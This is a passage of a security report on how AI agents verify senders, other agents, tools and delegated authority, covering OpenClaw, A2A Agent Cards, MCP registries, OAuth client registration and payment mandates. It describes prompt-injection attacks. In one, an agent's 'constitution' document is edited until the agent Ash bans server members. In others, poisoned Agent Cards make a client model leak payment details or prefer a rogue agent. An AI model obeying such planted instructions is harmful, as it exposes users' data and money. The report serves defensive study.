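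Their reply doesn't address the allowlist flaws. An agent that serves one person still has to recognise that person, and these flaws could let in a stranger even when the owner had listed nobody else. The maintainers treated the flaws as real vulnerabilities. The Slack advisory, OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*, says that OpenClaw's trust model is unchanged, but it counts crossing an allowlist among the exceptions to that trust.

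By July 2026 OpenClaw's intended use had also widened to include group chats and teams whose members trust each other. A team's allowlist has more people on it, and a company's Slack workspace may include colleagues or contractors who shouldn't command the agent. OpenClaw still recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust one another.

### Checking the sender outside the model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* puts "Identity first", then limits on where the agent can act, and "Model last". The last step means that designers should assume an attacker can manipulate the model and should limit the damage in advance. The page describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

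Suwansathit and colleagues propose requiring every adapter to use one shared component for the identity check. The adapter passes on the permanent ID that the chat platform assigned to the sender, and the component compares it with the allowlist. They judge that this would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. It needs no new cryptography, and the Nextcloud and Telegram repairs mostly involved deleting code. A mistake in the shared component would affect every app at once, but developers would have only one piece of code to check and fix.

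Numeric IDs are less convenient for owners because they are harder to find and read than names. OpenClaw still offers name matching for several apps, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams, but only if the owner turns on a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching".

The software must also enforce the result of the check outside the text the model reads, because a stranger can imitate that text. If the software withholds a stranger's message, or runs the agent without the tools for deleting files, no wording in the message can override the check.

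Even a correct sender check doesn't cover everything in a message. When the owner replies to a stranger's post, the stranger's words can enter the conversation. By default, OpenClaw passes quoted replies and thread history to the model as received, including text from people who aren't on the allowlist. A setting can filter that text out.

An attacker can also give an agent orders through a document, without copying anyone's name. In one *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied in every case. Ash removed several people from the server after the researcher added them to a list of banned members.

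Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection would remain even with an authentication layer. They are right about the constitution attack, but a sender check would have stopped the private-channel attack before the model read the message. An agent needs the check to keep strangers from giving it orders directly, and narrow permissions to limit what strangers' text can do when it arrives by another route.

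### Where the platform offers no stable identifier

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a chat system from the 1980s, identifies people mainly by nicknames. On networks that don't run a registration service, anyone can take a nickname once its user disconnects. OpenClaw's name-matching option is also available for IRC, and if it is turned on there, the agent accepts orders from whoever currently has the owner's nickname.

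A sender ID that appears to come from a chat platform may also be forged. Many chat services deliver messages through a webhook, an internet address to which the service sends each new message. In the ten advisories about this step, OpenClaw accepted such messages without properly checking that the chat service had sent them, so a stranger who could reach the address could forge a message, including its sender ID. The fixes require each message to carry a code computed with a secret shared by the service and the agent's software. For Twilio, which connects software to phone and text services, the unsafe behaviour had been a documented option, described as "less secure".

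Stable IDs also work only within one platform. An agent can't use Chris's Discord ID to verify an account called Chris on Telegram, so the owner has to add a separate binding for every app. Shapira and colleagues note that this gets harder as agents work across more systems, and they favour cryptographic proof or a second factor over any presented identity. The owner could sign orders with a key held on their phone. The adapter should check the signature itself and discard the message if the check fails. A password typed into the chat would be weaker because it would stay in the conversation history, and the model could later repeat it to someone else.

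## Agent Cards and tool listings: agents and tools that describe themselves

Even an agent that always recognises its owner may have to hand part of a job to a program run by strangers. The A2A protocol, which Google released in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent find another and send it a task. The agent looking for help, called the client, gets nearly all its information about the other agent from the Agent Card, which the other agent's operator writes.

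### How a client finds and chooses an agent

Suppose Harbour Foods runs a purchasing agent that needs an outside payment agent to settle a supplier's invoice. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the client three ways to find a card. It can fetch a file called agent-card.json from a fixed place on a domain it already knows, search a registry (a catalogue of agents), or use an address that its operator has put in its settings. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe what happens next:

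1. The client fetches the card of each candidate over a secure connection.
2. Its software copies the card's free text, such as the name, the description and the list of skills, into the text that the client's language model works from.
3. The model compares the candidates with the task and chooses one.
4. The client sends the task to the address on the chosen card, along with the details the task needs, such as the invoice and the account to charge.
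5. The remote agent does the work and returns a result, which the client passes to its user.

No person ever has to look at the card. A2A also has no fixed vocabulary for skills. Each skill is a name, a description and some tags, sometimes with example requests. The client therefore has to match a task to an agent using either a model's judgement or a routing table that its developer writes (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers).

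In version 1.0, released in March 2026, a card has 14 fields. Eight are required: the name, description, network addresses, version, technical capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. The other six are optional: the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, two fields on how a client must log in, and digital signatures. A card can be valid without naming the company behind the agent or including any proof of who wrote the card.

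### Who vouches for a payment processor's card?

Imagine that Northgate Payments is an established processor with the domain northgate.example. A fraudster registers northgate-pay.example and publishes this card there:

| Field | Content | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Northgate Payment Processor | Nobody |
| Description | Pays supplier invoices for Northgate customers | Nobody |
| Provider | Northgate Payments, northgate.example | Nobody |
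| Network address | A page on northgate-pay.example | A certificate authority, but only for control of that domain |
| Version | 2.1.0 | Nobody |
| Skills | Pay an invoice; refund a payment | Nobody |
| Capabilities and formats | Progress updates; text and data files | Nobody, though the client finds out when it tries them |
| Login method | API key | Nobody |
| Icon | Northgate's logo | Nobody |

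The card's login method tells the client how to prove its identity to the agent, but it does not verify the agent's identity. An impostor could use a false card to request the API key that Harbour Foods uses with the real Northgate, and a careless client might send it.

Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) uses a similar fake payment processor to illustrate what it calls the "business card problem": anyone can print a card that describes them as a doctor. Copying another agent's name is easy because A2A doesn't require names to be unique.

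The network address in an Agent Card need not be on the domain where the client found the card. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only that address. A client can catch some of these copies by comparing the two domains. The A2A library in Docs.rs' *zeph-a2a 0.22.1* includes this check, but the developer has to turn it on.

### How an operator signs a card

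Version 1.0 sets out exactly how an operator can sign a card. Two copies of a card may have the same content but list the fields in a different order or use different spacing, and either difference would change the digest. The signer and the client therefore first have to turn the card into an identical string of characters, its canonical form:

1. The operator's software takes out the signatures field, since a signature can't cover itself, and removes most fields left at their default values.
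2. It sorts the remaining fields into a standard order, removes unnecessary spaces, and writes numbers and text in one prescribed way.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header may also contain the address of a file that holds the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with the private key and adds the result to the card.

The client puts the card it received into canonical form in the same way. It then gets the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the network address since the operator signed the card, the check fails.

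Operators don't have to sign their cards, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. According to the *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing and checking are separate options that a developer has to turn on. Once checking is on, AG2 rejects every unsigned card. This is strict but sensible, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature.

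A client that fetches a card directly from northgate.example already knows which domain it came from, because the website's certificate verifies the domain. The signature is more useful when the card comes from elsewhere, such as a registry or a stored copy. It can also reveal that an intruder has changed the card on Northgate's web server, if the client got Northgate's public key from somewhere the intruder couldn't alter.

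A signature doesn't make the card's contents true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still exaggerate the agent's skills or contain text meant to steer the client's model.

### Which key belongs to which company?

The fraudster can sign the false Northgate card too. They create a key pair, put the public key on northgate-pay.example, and write its address in the signature's header. A client that follows the specification's steps fetches the key and finds the signature valid. According to the specification, a signature lets the client verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider". But the verification steps don't require the client to compare the key's address with the provider named on the card. Ghumare warns developers that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity, so the client must decide separately whether to trust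 the organisation behind the key.

The client's operator can install Northgate's public key in advance, using a copy from a source they trust. AG2 assumes this arrangement when it describes a signature as tying a card to "a key the client already trusts". The zeph-a2a library accepts only keys that its operator has supplied and never follows the address in the card, partly because an attacker could use that address to make the client request files from a private network. Installing keys in advance works well between established partners but doesn't help with an agent that the client has just discovered.

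A client can use domains to check unfamiliar agents, as websites do with signed crawlers. It would require the key file, the network address and the provider's website to be on one domain. The fraudster's card would fail because it lists northgate.example as the provider's website. If it listed northgate-pay.example instead, the card would pass, and the client would face the usual problem of spotting a lookalike domain.

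Within a single company, the platform that starts the agents can certify their identities. Red Hat is building this into Kagenti, open-source software that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. When an agent starts, the platform issues it a certificate naming the account it runs under, and software signs the card with the matching key. Kagenti then checks whether that account may serve that card. If not, depending on the settings, Kagenti either logs a warning or marks the card as untrusted and can cut off most of the agent's network access. An attacker who tampers with the card before the company installs the agent would get past this check, because the program serving the false card is genuine. To close that gap, Red Hat is exploring signatures made when the software is built.

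A third party could vouch for the agent when it deals with another company. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an open project that derives an agent's identifier from its registration with the service its company already uses for staff logins, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. An issuer signs an "Agent Badge" containing the Agent Card, and other companies can check the badge even if they have never dealt with the agent. AGNTCY also lets organisations issue identities to themselves. It notes that verifying a badge establishes where it came from, but not whether to trust the issuer. Harbour Foods would still have to find out which issuer is authorised to vouch for Northgate's agents.

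### What a false card can do

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot a copied card by reading it. The study used a language model to produce sets of one genuine card and ten altered copies, then asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the genuine one. On average, they failed 82.0% of the time on cards for travel agents, 81.6% on healthcare and 82.8% on finance, only slightly better than the roughly 91% failure rate expected from random guessing. A client would rarely face ten copies at once, and newer models may do better, but the test suggests that a card's text gives a model little evidence of who wrote it.

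In a similar test on the Agent Network Protocol, another system through which agents find one another, the failure rate was 98%.

Li and colleagues also tested capability cloaking, their name for an attack in which an agent has an accurate-looking card but hidden functions. They put one such agent into a small system built from the A2A project's own sample code and running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system never detected the attack, and its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Sample code is written to demonstrate a protocol, so the attack's 100% success rate mostly shows that nothing in the system looked for a mismatch between the agent and its card. A signature on the card wouldn't have helped, because the card was authentic. The researchers recommend software that monitors agents and flags behaviour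 their cards don't mention.

An exaggerated self-description can be enough to win an agent a task. *Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, describes a test with four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and one was a rogue agent whose card exaggerated its abilities and included a request that clients prefer it. When the consultant asked for a conversion from pounds to dollars, the client's model identified the currency agent as suitable but chose the rogue agent. The rogue agent would then receive the user's data and could return a slightly wrong exchange rate. LevelBlue reports only one question, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

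Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a more damaging attack, on a simulated client that books hotels through other agents and can also send web requests. The client had collected and stored Agent Cards in advance, including one with hidden instructions in its description. When a customer asked for a room, the client gave all the cards to its model, which sent the customer's name, travel dates and payment card details to the attacker's address before passing on the booking as usual. Because the booking went ahead, the customer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

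In LevelBlue's test, the model had to choose the attacker's agent for the task, but Keysight's attack worked through the client's own tools. Because the model reads every stored card with each request, a poisoned card might cause a leak even when the model chooses a different agent. Keysight sells software that simulates attacks, including this one, and gives no success rate for it. Keysight's example supports David C's advice to use ordinary software to limit what a model can do. If the client's software had allowed web requests only to approved addresses, it would have blocked the leak whatever the model decided.

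### Real cards on the public internet

Few public websites had an Agent Card in 2026. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested one from each of 36.1 million domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) checked 22,341 hosts connected with companies that offer software interfaces, where cards were more likely to be found. Of the 20,185 that answered, 65 (about 0.3%) had a card. Fifteen of these cards were at the address that A2A used before version 0.3, where a current client wouldn't look.

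Lane reports that only ten of the 65 cards had the correct structure, but this count is probably too low. Lane treats supportedInterfaces, the field for network addresses, as a mistake, although version 1.0 of the protocol requires it. The checks seem to follow an older version, so some of the cards marked as faulty may have been up to date. Neither survey covers cards inside company networks, where businesses may use A2A most.

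Two people on Guirao Aguilera's team independently read all 310 cards and labelled each as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion, ending with 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description included an instruction to readers to rank it first when recommending such tools. That is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft, although the LevelBlue test used the same technique.

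The two readers labeled the cards from their text alone. They would probably have called the false Northgate card benign, because it has a plain description and no hidden instructions. The study therefore indicates that manipulative wording is rare on public cards, but it doesn't measure how many cards use another company's name.

### Software that screens cards

The same researchers built SecCard, a program that checks a card before the client's model reads it. It first confirms that the card has the required fields. Fixed rules then search for warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and unsupported superlatives. Finally, a language model with no tools and no memory judges whether the text is deceptive. A card that fools this model still can't make it send data anywhere.

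They tested nine models as the judge in three ways. In the first test, the judges read the 310 real cards, with the 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one counted together as untrusted. In the second, they read 60 benign real cards and 600 altered versions, one for each of ten kinds of attack. The third used 260 false cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the results for five of the nine judges:

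| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught | Benign real cards wrongly flagged | Altered cards caught | Invented cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every untrusted card but flagged nearly half of the benign ones, so a client using it would turn away many honest agents. Judging by the percentages, GPT-5.5 made 17 mistakes on the real cards (three untrusted cards missed and 14 false alarms), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made seven (five missed and two false alarms). Gemini did much worse on the altered and invented cards, where there were more attacks to find. A company choosing a judge has to estimate how many hostile cards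 its client will meet.

Mistral Nemo fell from 96.4% to 25.8% partly because the scoring became stricter. In the last two tests, a judge had to label a malicious card malicious, while in the first, labeling it suspicious was enough. But Mistral Nemo also missed most of the merely suspicious cards in the last two tests, so it was a weak judge by either standard.

In the researchers' main result, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the 60 benign originals. That false alarm rate may be misleadingly low. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5% of those 60 cards but 25.9% of the 282 benign cards from which the researchers randomly drew them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The rates for all 282 cards are a better guide to false alarms, and GPT-5.5's rate on them was 5.0%.

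The tests also don't show how often the attacks would have worked on a client without SecCard, because the researchers measured detection and never let a client act on the cards. The judge looks for deceptive text, so it has little chance of catching an impostor whose card reads like any other payment processor's.

### Tools that describe themselves

Some of the cards that Lane found didn't lead to an A2A agent. The software company Pydantic, for example, publishes a card that points to a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a way for agents to reach tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as sending email or searching a database. The agent's software connects to the server and receives each tool's name and description, which the model uses to decide which tool to call. Whoever writes the server chooses its name and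 the names and descriptions of its tools.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten attacks on Agent Cards would work unchanged on MCP, and that MCP can make the damage worse. People often install MCP servers as packages that run on their own computers with access to their files and accounts. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, so a description that was harmless when the user connected may not stay that way.

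The best-known case of a false MCP server involves Postmark, an email-sending service for companies. Postmark keeps the code for its MCP server, postmark-mcp, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Another developer copied it and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. The security company Koi, which discovered the fraud, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

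The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package had 1,500 downloads a week. Nobody knows how many emails the developer received, since some downloads come from automated systems and some users would have stayed on an older version. The developer, who used the name "phanpak", later deleted the package, according to The Hacker News (2025). OSV published its entry for the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

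Package names on npm are unique, but npm and GitHub assign names separately, so this didn't protect Postmark. The developer was the rightful holder of "postmark-mcp" on npm, while Postmark used the name on GitHub. Anyone who knew the name from GitHub and typed it into npm's installer got the copy.

Reading the code before installing it would not have helped anyone who chose version 1.0.15 or earlier. An agent's user would also have trouble noticing a change like this, because the tool still sends the email and reports success.

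### The official MCP registry

The MCP project now runs an official registry, still in preview, that ties each server's name to an account or a domain. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers must log in to list a server, and their login method determines which names they can use. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can use only names that begin with io.github.alice, while someone who proves control of example.com can use names that begin with com.example, the domain written backwards. Publishers must also show that they control the listed package, according to Glama (2026), which reproduces the registry's rules.

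Under these rules, phanpak could have listed the package, because it was theirs, but only under a name beginning with io.github.phanpak or a domain they controlled, which ruled out Postmark's. A careful reader could have seen from the first half of the name that the listing didn't come from Postmark.

Whether anyone would see the part of the name that the registry checked depends on other companies. According to another page of the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry's designers expect marketplaces to copy its entries and apps to read those marketplaces rather than use the registry directly. A marketplace that shows only "postmark-mcp" and a logo would hide the checked part, much as phone apps show an email's display name and hide the address.

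The checks also cover only the server's name. The developer still writes the tool names and descriptions, and can later release a harmful version under the verified name. The working group that runs the registry plans for this with moderation and public reports, according to its Model Context Protocol page, but these measures take effect only after somebody notices a problem.

### What registries check before they list an agent

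For agents there is no official registry. The A2A specification mentions catalogues as one way of finding cards, but it doesn't define a standard interface for them, as *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a guide to the protocol, notes. Several projects have built or proposed one, with different checks:

| Registry or proposal | What it checks before listing | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Registry, a community directory | The domain serves a valid Agent Card | Any name or skill the card's author writes |
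| APIs.io, Lane's catalogue | The company's own host serves a card, whose structure APIs.io then grades | False statements in a well-formed card |
| Official MCP Registry | The publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the name, and the package | Lookalike domains, harmful updates |
| AGNTCY | An issuer has signed the agent's badge | Badges from issuers that nobody should trust |
| Kagenti, within one company | The right internal account serves the card | Cards altered before installation |

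The A2A Registry sums up its approach as "We trust the agent card". Anyone whose domain serves a valid card can list the agent with a single request. This makes it easy for small developers to join, but the registry would also accept the false Northgate card, including its provider name. The listing proves that somebody controls northgate-pay.example, but a client searching for "Northgate" would find the name before the domain.

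Lane, writing for APIs.io, makes the stronger claim that an Agent Card is one of the few signals that is "impossible to fake", because it must come from the provider's own host. This is fair as a claim about the card's origin, since an outsider can't put a card on northgate.example without breaking in. But it doesn't extend to the card's contents, because the host's owner can write anything there.

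Another proposal, a draft called Agentic Resource Discovery, would let companies publish a catalogue of their agents and MCP servers at a fixed place on their own domains, where registries would read it (specification.website, *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*). If Northgate published a catalogue, a registry could detect that the agent on northgate-pay.example wasn't listed, but only if it already knew that northgate.example was the right domain to check.

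Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes proposals that handle discovery, description and trust separately. A short DNS record gives a client the location of a company's agent and the protocol it uses, a card or registry entry describes what the agent can do, and a separate layer handles trust and authorisation. This separation is useful because an agent's operator is well placed to describe the agent, but its claims about its own identity are weak evidence.

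None of these checks resembles the ones that countries apply to text message sender names, which require a company number and, in Australia, a legitimate reason to use the name. An agent registry could require the same. It would then have to decide which firm may use a name that several honest firms share, a problem certificate authorities encountered with Stripe. It would also lose some of the openness that lets anyone publish an agent.

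A company can avoid much of this by keeping its own catalogue. The A2A Project lists catalogues for a single company or team among the uses of a registry, and IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey, distinguishes finding an agent before a task begins from searching for one during it. Staff at Harbour Foods could confirm Northgate's domain and public key through a contact they already had, and add both to the list that the purchasing agent uses. The agent could then no longer hire a payment processor that nobody at the company had heard of, but it could still search openly for agents that receive no money and no private data.

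## Delegation and payment: proving whom an agent acts for

A list of approved agents protects the company that uses them. A business that receives an order from someone else's agent still has to decide whether that agent is acting for a real customer.

Suppose that Maria Lopez of Harbour Foods tells an AI assistant to buy her a train ticket for no more than 200 euros. The company at reader.example runs the assistant. When the assistant contacts the railway's booking system, it makes three claims, whether or not it spells them out:

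- Software: this is the reader.example assistant, running the code and the model that its makers released.
- Operator: the company at reader.example runs it.
- Authority: Maria has asked it to buy this ticket and allows up to 200 euros.

A signed web request proves which company operates the assistant. Even if the company could also prove which software the assistant runs, the railway would see the same proofs if Maria had asked only for the timetable, if she had set a limit of 50 euros, or if a stranger had tricked the assistant into buying a ticket for somebody else. Email's Sender field has the same gap, since it names the person who sent a message on a boss's behalf without showing that the boss agreed to it.

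*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, so the key doesn't identify which agent made a request.

### The program's name on the consent screen

People already give programs limited authority through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your contacts. The app never learns the password:

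1. The app sends the user's browser to the service that holds the account, along with the app's identifier and a return address.
2. The user logs in, and the service shows a consent screen with the app's name and the access it wants.
3. If the user agrees, the service sends a one-time code to the return address.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string that opens only the parts of the account that the user approved.

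The name in step 2 often comes from the app's developer. In May 2017 somebody called an app "Google Docs" and spread it by email. The consent screen was Google's own, so users who checked that they were on a real Google page found nothing wrong. According to Google's statement in Fordham University's *Google Provides Explanation on Recent Google Docs Campaign* (2017), the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, or roughly a million people, before the company stopped it after about an hour. The app had read their contact information.

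Tom's Hardware reports that clicking on the name revealed the attacker's email address, and that researchers had warned of this trick in 2011. Google then began checking the names of new apps, but the security company Proofpoint found a way around the checks through Google's own scripting service.

### How MCP clients introduce themselves

A large service can require developers to register before their apps may ask for access, which leaves a record of who they are. MCP users, however, can connect any client (the program they work in, such as Claude Desktop) to any server, and the two developers may not know of each other. In March 2025 the MCP specification therefore began to recommend dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself on first contact. The client sends its name, logo and return address without proof and receives an identifier.

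Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, gives the example of two apps that both register as "Acme Wallet" with the same logo. Each gets its own identifier, but the consent screen shows users the same name and logo for both. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers warned on its blog that a malicious client could pose as Claude Desktop in this way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that dynamic client registration creates many anonymous clients with no accountable developer behind them.

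Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. The researchers could test 119 of the 1,118 end to end. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic registration. These flaw rates may not apply to servers that require manual registration, which the researchers did not test.

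### A client description at a web address

The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 preferred another method, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, deprecates dynamic registration. The client's identifier is now a web address where its developer publishes a description. If Maria's assistant connects to the railway's MCP server, it goes like this:

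1. The assistant sends Maria's browser to the railway's login service and gives reader.example/assistant.json as its identifier.
2. The service fetches that file, which contains the assistant's name, logo and permitted return addresses.
3. It checks that the identifier inside the file matches the web address exactly, and that the assistant's return address is on the list.
4. It shows Maria the consent screen. If she agrees, it sends the code to the return address.

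This proves that whoever controls reader.example published the description and chose the return addresses. An impostor can present the same identifier, but the code then goes to reader.example, not the impostor. The developer can also publish a public key in the file so that the client can sign its requests, though MCP doesn't require this.

The name on the screen is still self-asserted. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the IETF draft behind the method, warns that a malicious client can copy another's name or logo, and recommends showing the domain as well. A service could also hide the names of clients that nobody has reviewed, or show an extra warning to the first 100 people who authorise a client. Parecki concedes that lookalike domains still get through, and that a service that ignores the domain is hardly safer from impostors than before. If a developer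 lets the domain lapse, its next owner takes over the client's identity.

Desktop programs are the hardest case because they usually receive the authorization code on the user's own computer, at an address called localhost. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) describes how a malicious program can exploit this. The program presents the genuine client's identifier, so the service fetches the correct file and the user sees the correct name. It then collects the code by listening at the same localhost address.

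Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the service to display the return address's host name and recommends a further warning for clients that use only localhost. But the genuine program and an attacker's program can both use localhost, so users can't tell them apart by the host name. The attacker must first get a program running on the user's machine, which is harder than sending a link. MCP's maintainers suggest that the developer's server log the user in and then issue a short-lived signed statement for the client. Carleton and Parecki note that an attacker could still relay requests to that server.

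Consent also tends to cover a type of access, such as buying tickets on Maria's account, rather than one ticket at one price. The assistant may not be the last program to act for the user. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 81 of the 119 servers connected to a further service on the user's behalf. MCP forbids a server to pass on the token it received, so each further connection needs its own proof of authority.

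### A 200-euro limit, signed step by step

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a token that grows as work passes from one agent to the next. In the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), each party adds a block and signs it with its own key, and nobody can remove or rewrite earlier blocks without breaking the signatures. Suppose that Maria's assistant hands the search for trains to a specialist agent. The search agent then holds a token with the first two of these blocks, and may add the last when it has finished:

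| Block | Signed by | Gives authority to | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Maria | The assistant | Search, buy, delegate | €200 | 30 minutes |
| Delegation | The assistant | The search agent | Search | €0 | 10 minutes |
| Completion | The search agent | Nobody | None; it records a digest of the result and the cost | None | None |

The authority block also limits how many times agents may pass the work on, and the delegation block must state a purpose, such as "find trains to Paris on Friday". The assistant keeps a copy with only the authority block and uses that copy to buy the ticket.

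Now suppose that a prompt injection makes the search agent try to buy a ticket for 180 euros. The railway's software does the following:

1. It gets the public keys of Maria and the assistant and checks the signature on each block.
2. It checks the expiry times, the number of handovers and the stated purpose.
3. It compares the request with every block. Maria's block would allow a purchase of 180 euros, but the assistant's block allows only searches, so the software refuses.

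The search agent could add another block that gives it 500 euros to spend. Its signature on that block would be valid, but a request has to satisfy all the blocks together, so the new block can't cancel the assistant's limit. Prakash calls this "a cryptographic guarantee, not a runtime policy", but the signatures guarantee only that the limits arrive intact. The railway's software still has to compare the request with them, and Prakash acknowledges that the protocol assumes an honest and correctly built verifier.

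In OAuth, the assistant would instead request a narrower token from a login service and give it to the search agent. OAuth's token exchange standard has a field for who is acting for whom, and its entries can be nested, so Prakash's objection that the new token has no record of the original chain is too strong. AGNTCY uses that field in a sample token that names the user and two agents. AIP's clearer advantage is that the assistant can narrow its authority by itself, without a login service that both companies trust.

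The checks are fast. A short token for a single handover takes 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each further block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five handovers stays under 2.5 kilobytes. In ten trials with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so these times exclude the time needed to fetch an unfamiliar company's keys over the internet.

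AIP also blocked all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test. The test repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, so the result shows that six checks work. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. It missed an agent passing work on too many times and an agent leaving the purpose blank, both of which break AIP's own rules. An agent can also hide its purpose by writing a false one.

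### What the signed chain leaves open

A 200-euro limit in AIP applies to each use of the token, not to total spending. The assistant could buy a 150-euro ticket from each of two railways, and both would find the purchase within the limit. Prakash leaves tracking the total to whatever software runs the agents. Someone could also copy the token and reuse it until it expires, because version 1 has no working system for cancelling a token early and relies instead on lifetimes under an hour.

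The railway also has to know that the key on the authority block is Maria's. AIP lets a company publish its keys on its own domain, in a document signed with one of those keys. Prakash argues that this signature would expose a forged document even if an attacker took over the domain, but that is true only if the verifier already has the old key. An attacker could put a new key in the document and sign with it, as the fraudster did with the false Northgate card, and a railway dealing with the agent for the first time would not notice. Maria is a private customer and probably has no domain on which to publish a key.

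A2A has a related gap. An agent using it can pause a task to ask for approval, and the request can pass back through several agents to a person, but according to AGNTCY, the protocol doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. A2A requests also have no field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY proposes adding one, provided that what a caller declares can only narrow its permissions. It also proposes that approvals name the task, the action and the thing acted on. Maria's reasons for the trip would help her decide whether to approve a purchase, but the railway's software can't check the purchase against reasons written as prose.

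### Who vouches for a payment, and who loses the money

Payment companies see more of the transaction than the railway does, and they already know who holds the card. Three schemes announced in 2025 vouch for different things:

| Scheme | Who vouches | What the seller or bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The customer, by signing a "mandate" | The customer approved this basket, or set conditions such as a price limit for a later purchase |
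| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent, by signing its request, and Visa, which publishes approved agents' keys | A recognised agent sent this request |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard, which registers agents and issues substitute card numbers for them | This agent may use this card |

For Maria's ticket, the signature in Visa's scheme mainly supports the claim about the operator. Google's mandate addresses authority directly because it includes the 200-euro limit. With Mastercard's substitute number, the check happens in the card system, which handles every charge and can therefore keep the running total that AIP lacks. Prakash also mentions Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a proposal for a signed audit trail of agents' purchases.

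A signature is evidence in a dispute, but card rules and consumer law decide who pays. In the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, though the customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss. If a thief used Maria's card through a false agent, she would have a good claim to a refund, and the bank and the railway would settle the loss under the card network's rules. If her own assistant spent 260 euros, a signed limit of 200 would help her show that she hadn't agreed to the payment.

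A 190-euro ticket for the wrong day is a harder case. The purchase is within every signed limit, so the mandate counts against Maria, and she depends on the railway's refund policy or her contract with reader.example. The law gives little guidance on how to divide such losses. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

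### What anchors an agent's identity

Every scheme needs some way to link a key to an agent, and the main options rest on different foundations:

| Type of identity | What anchors it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Domain registries and certificate authorities | Lookalikes, hijacked or lapsed domains |
| Self-certifying key | Nothing external; the identifier is the public key | Replacing a key means starting a new identity |
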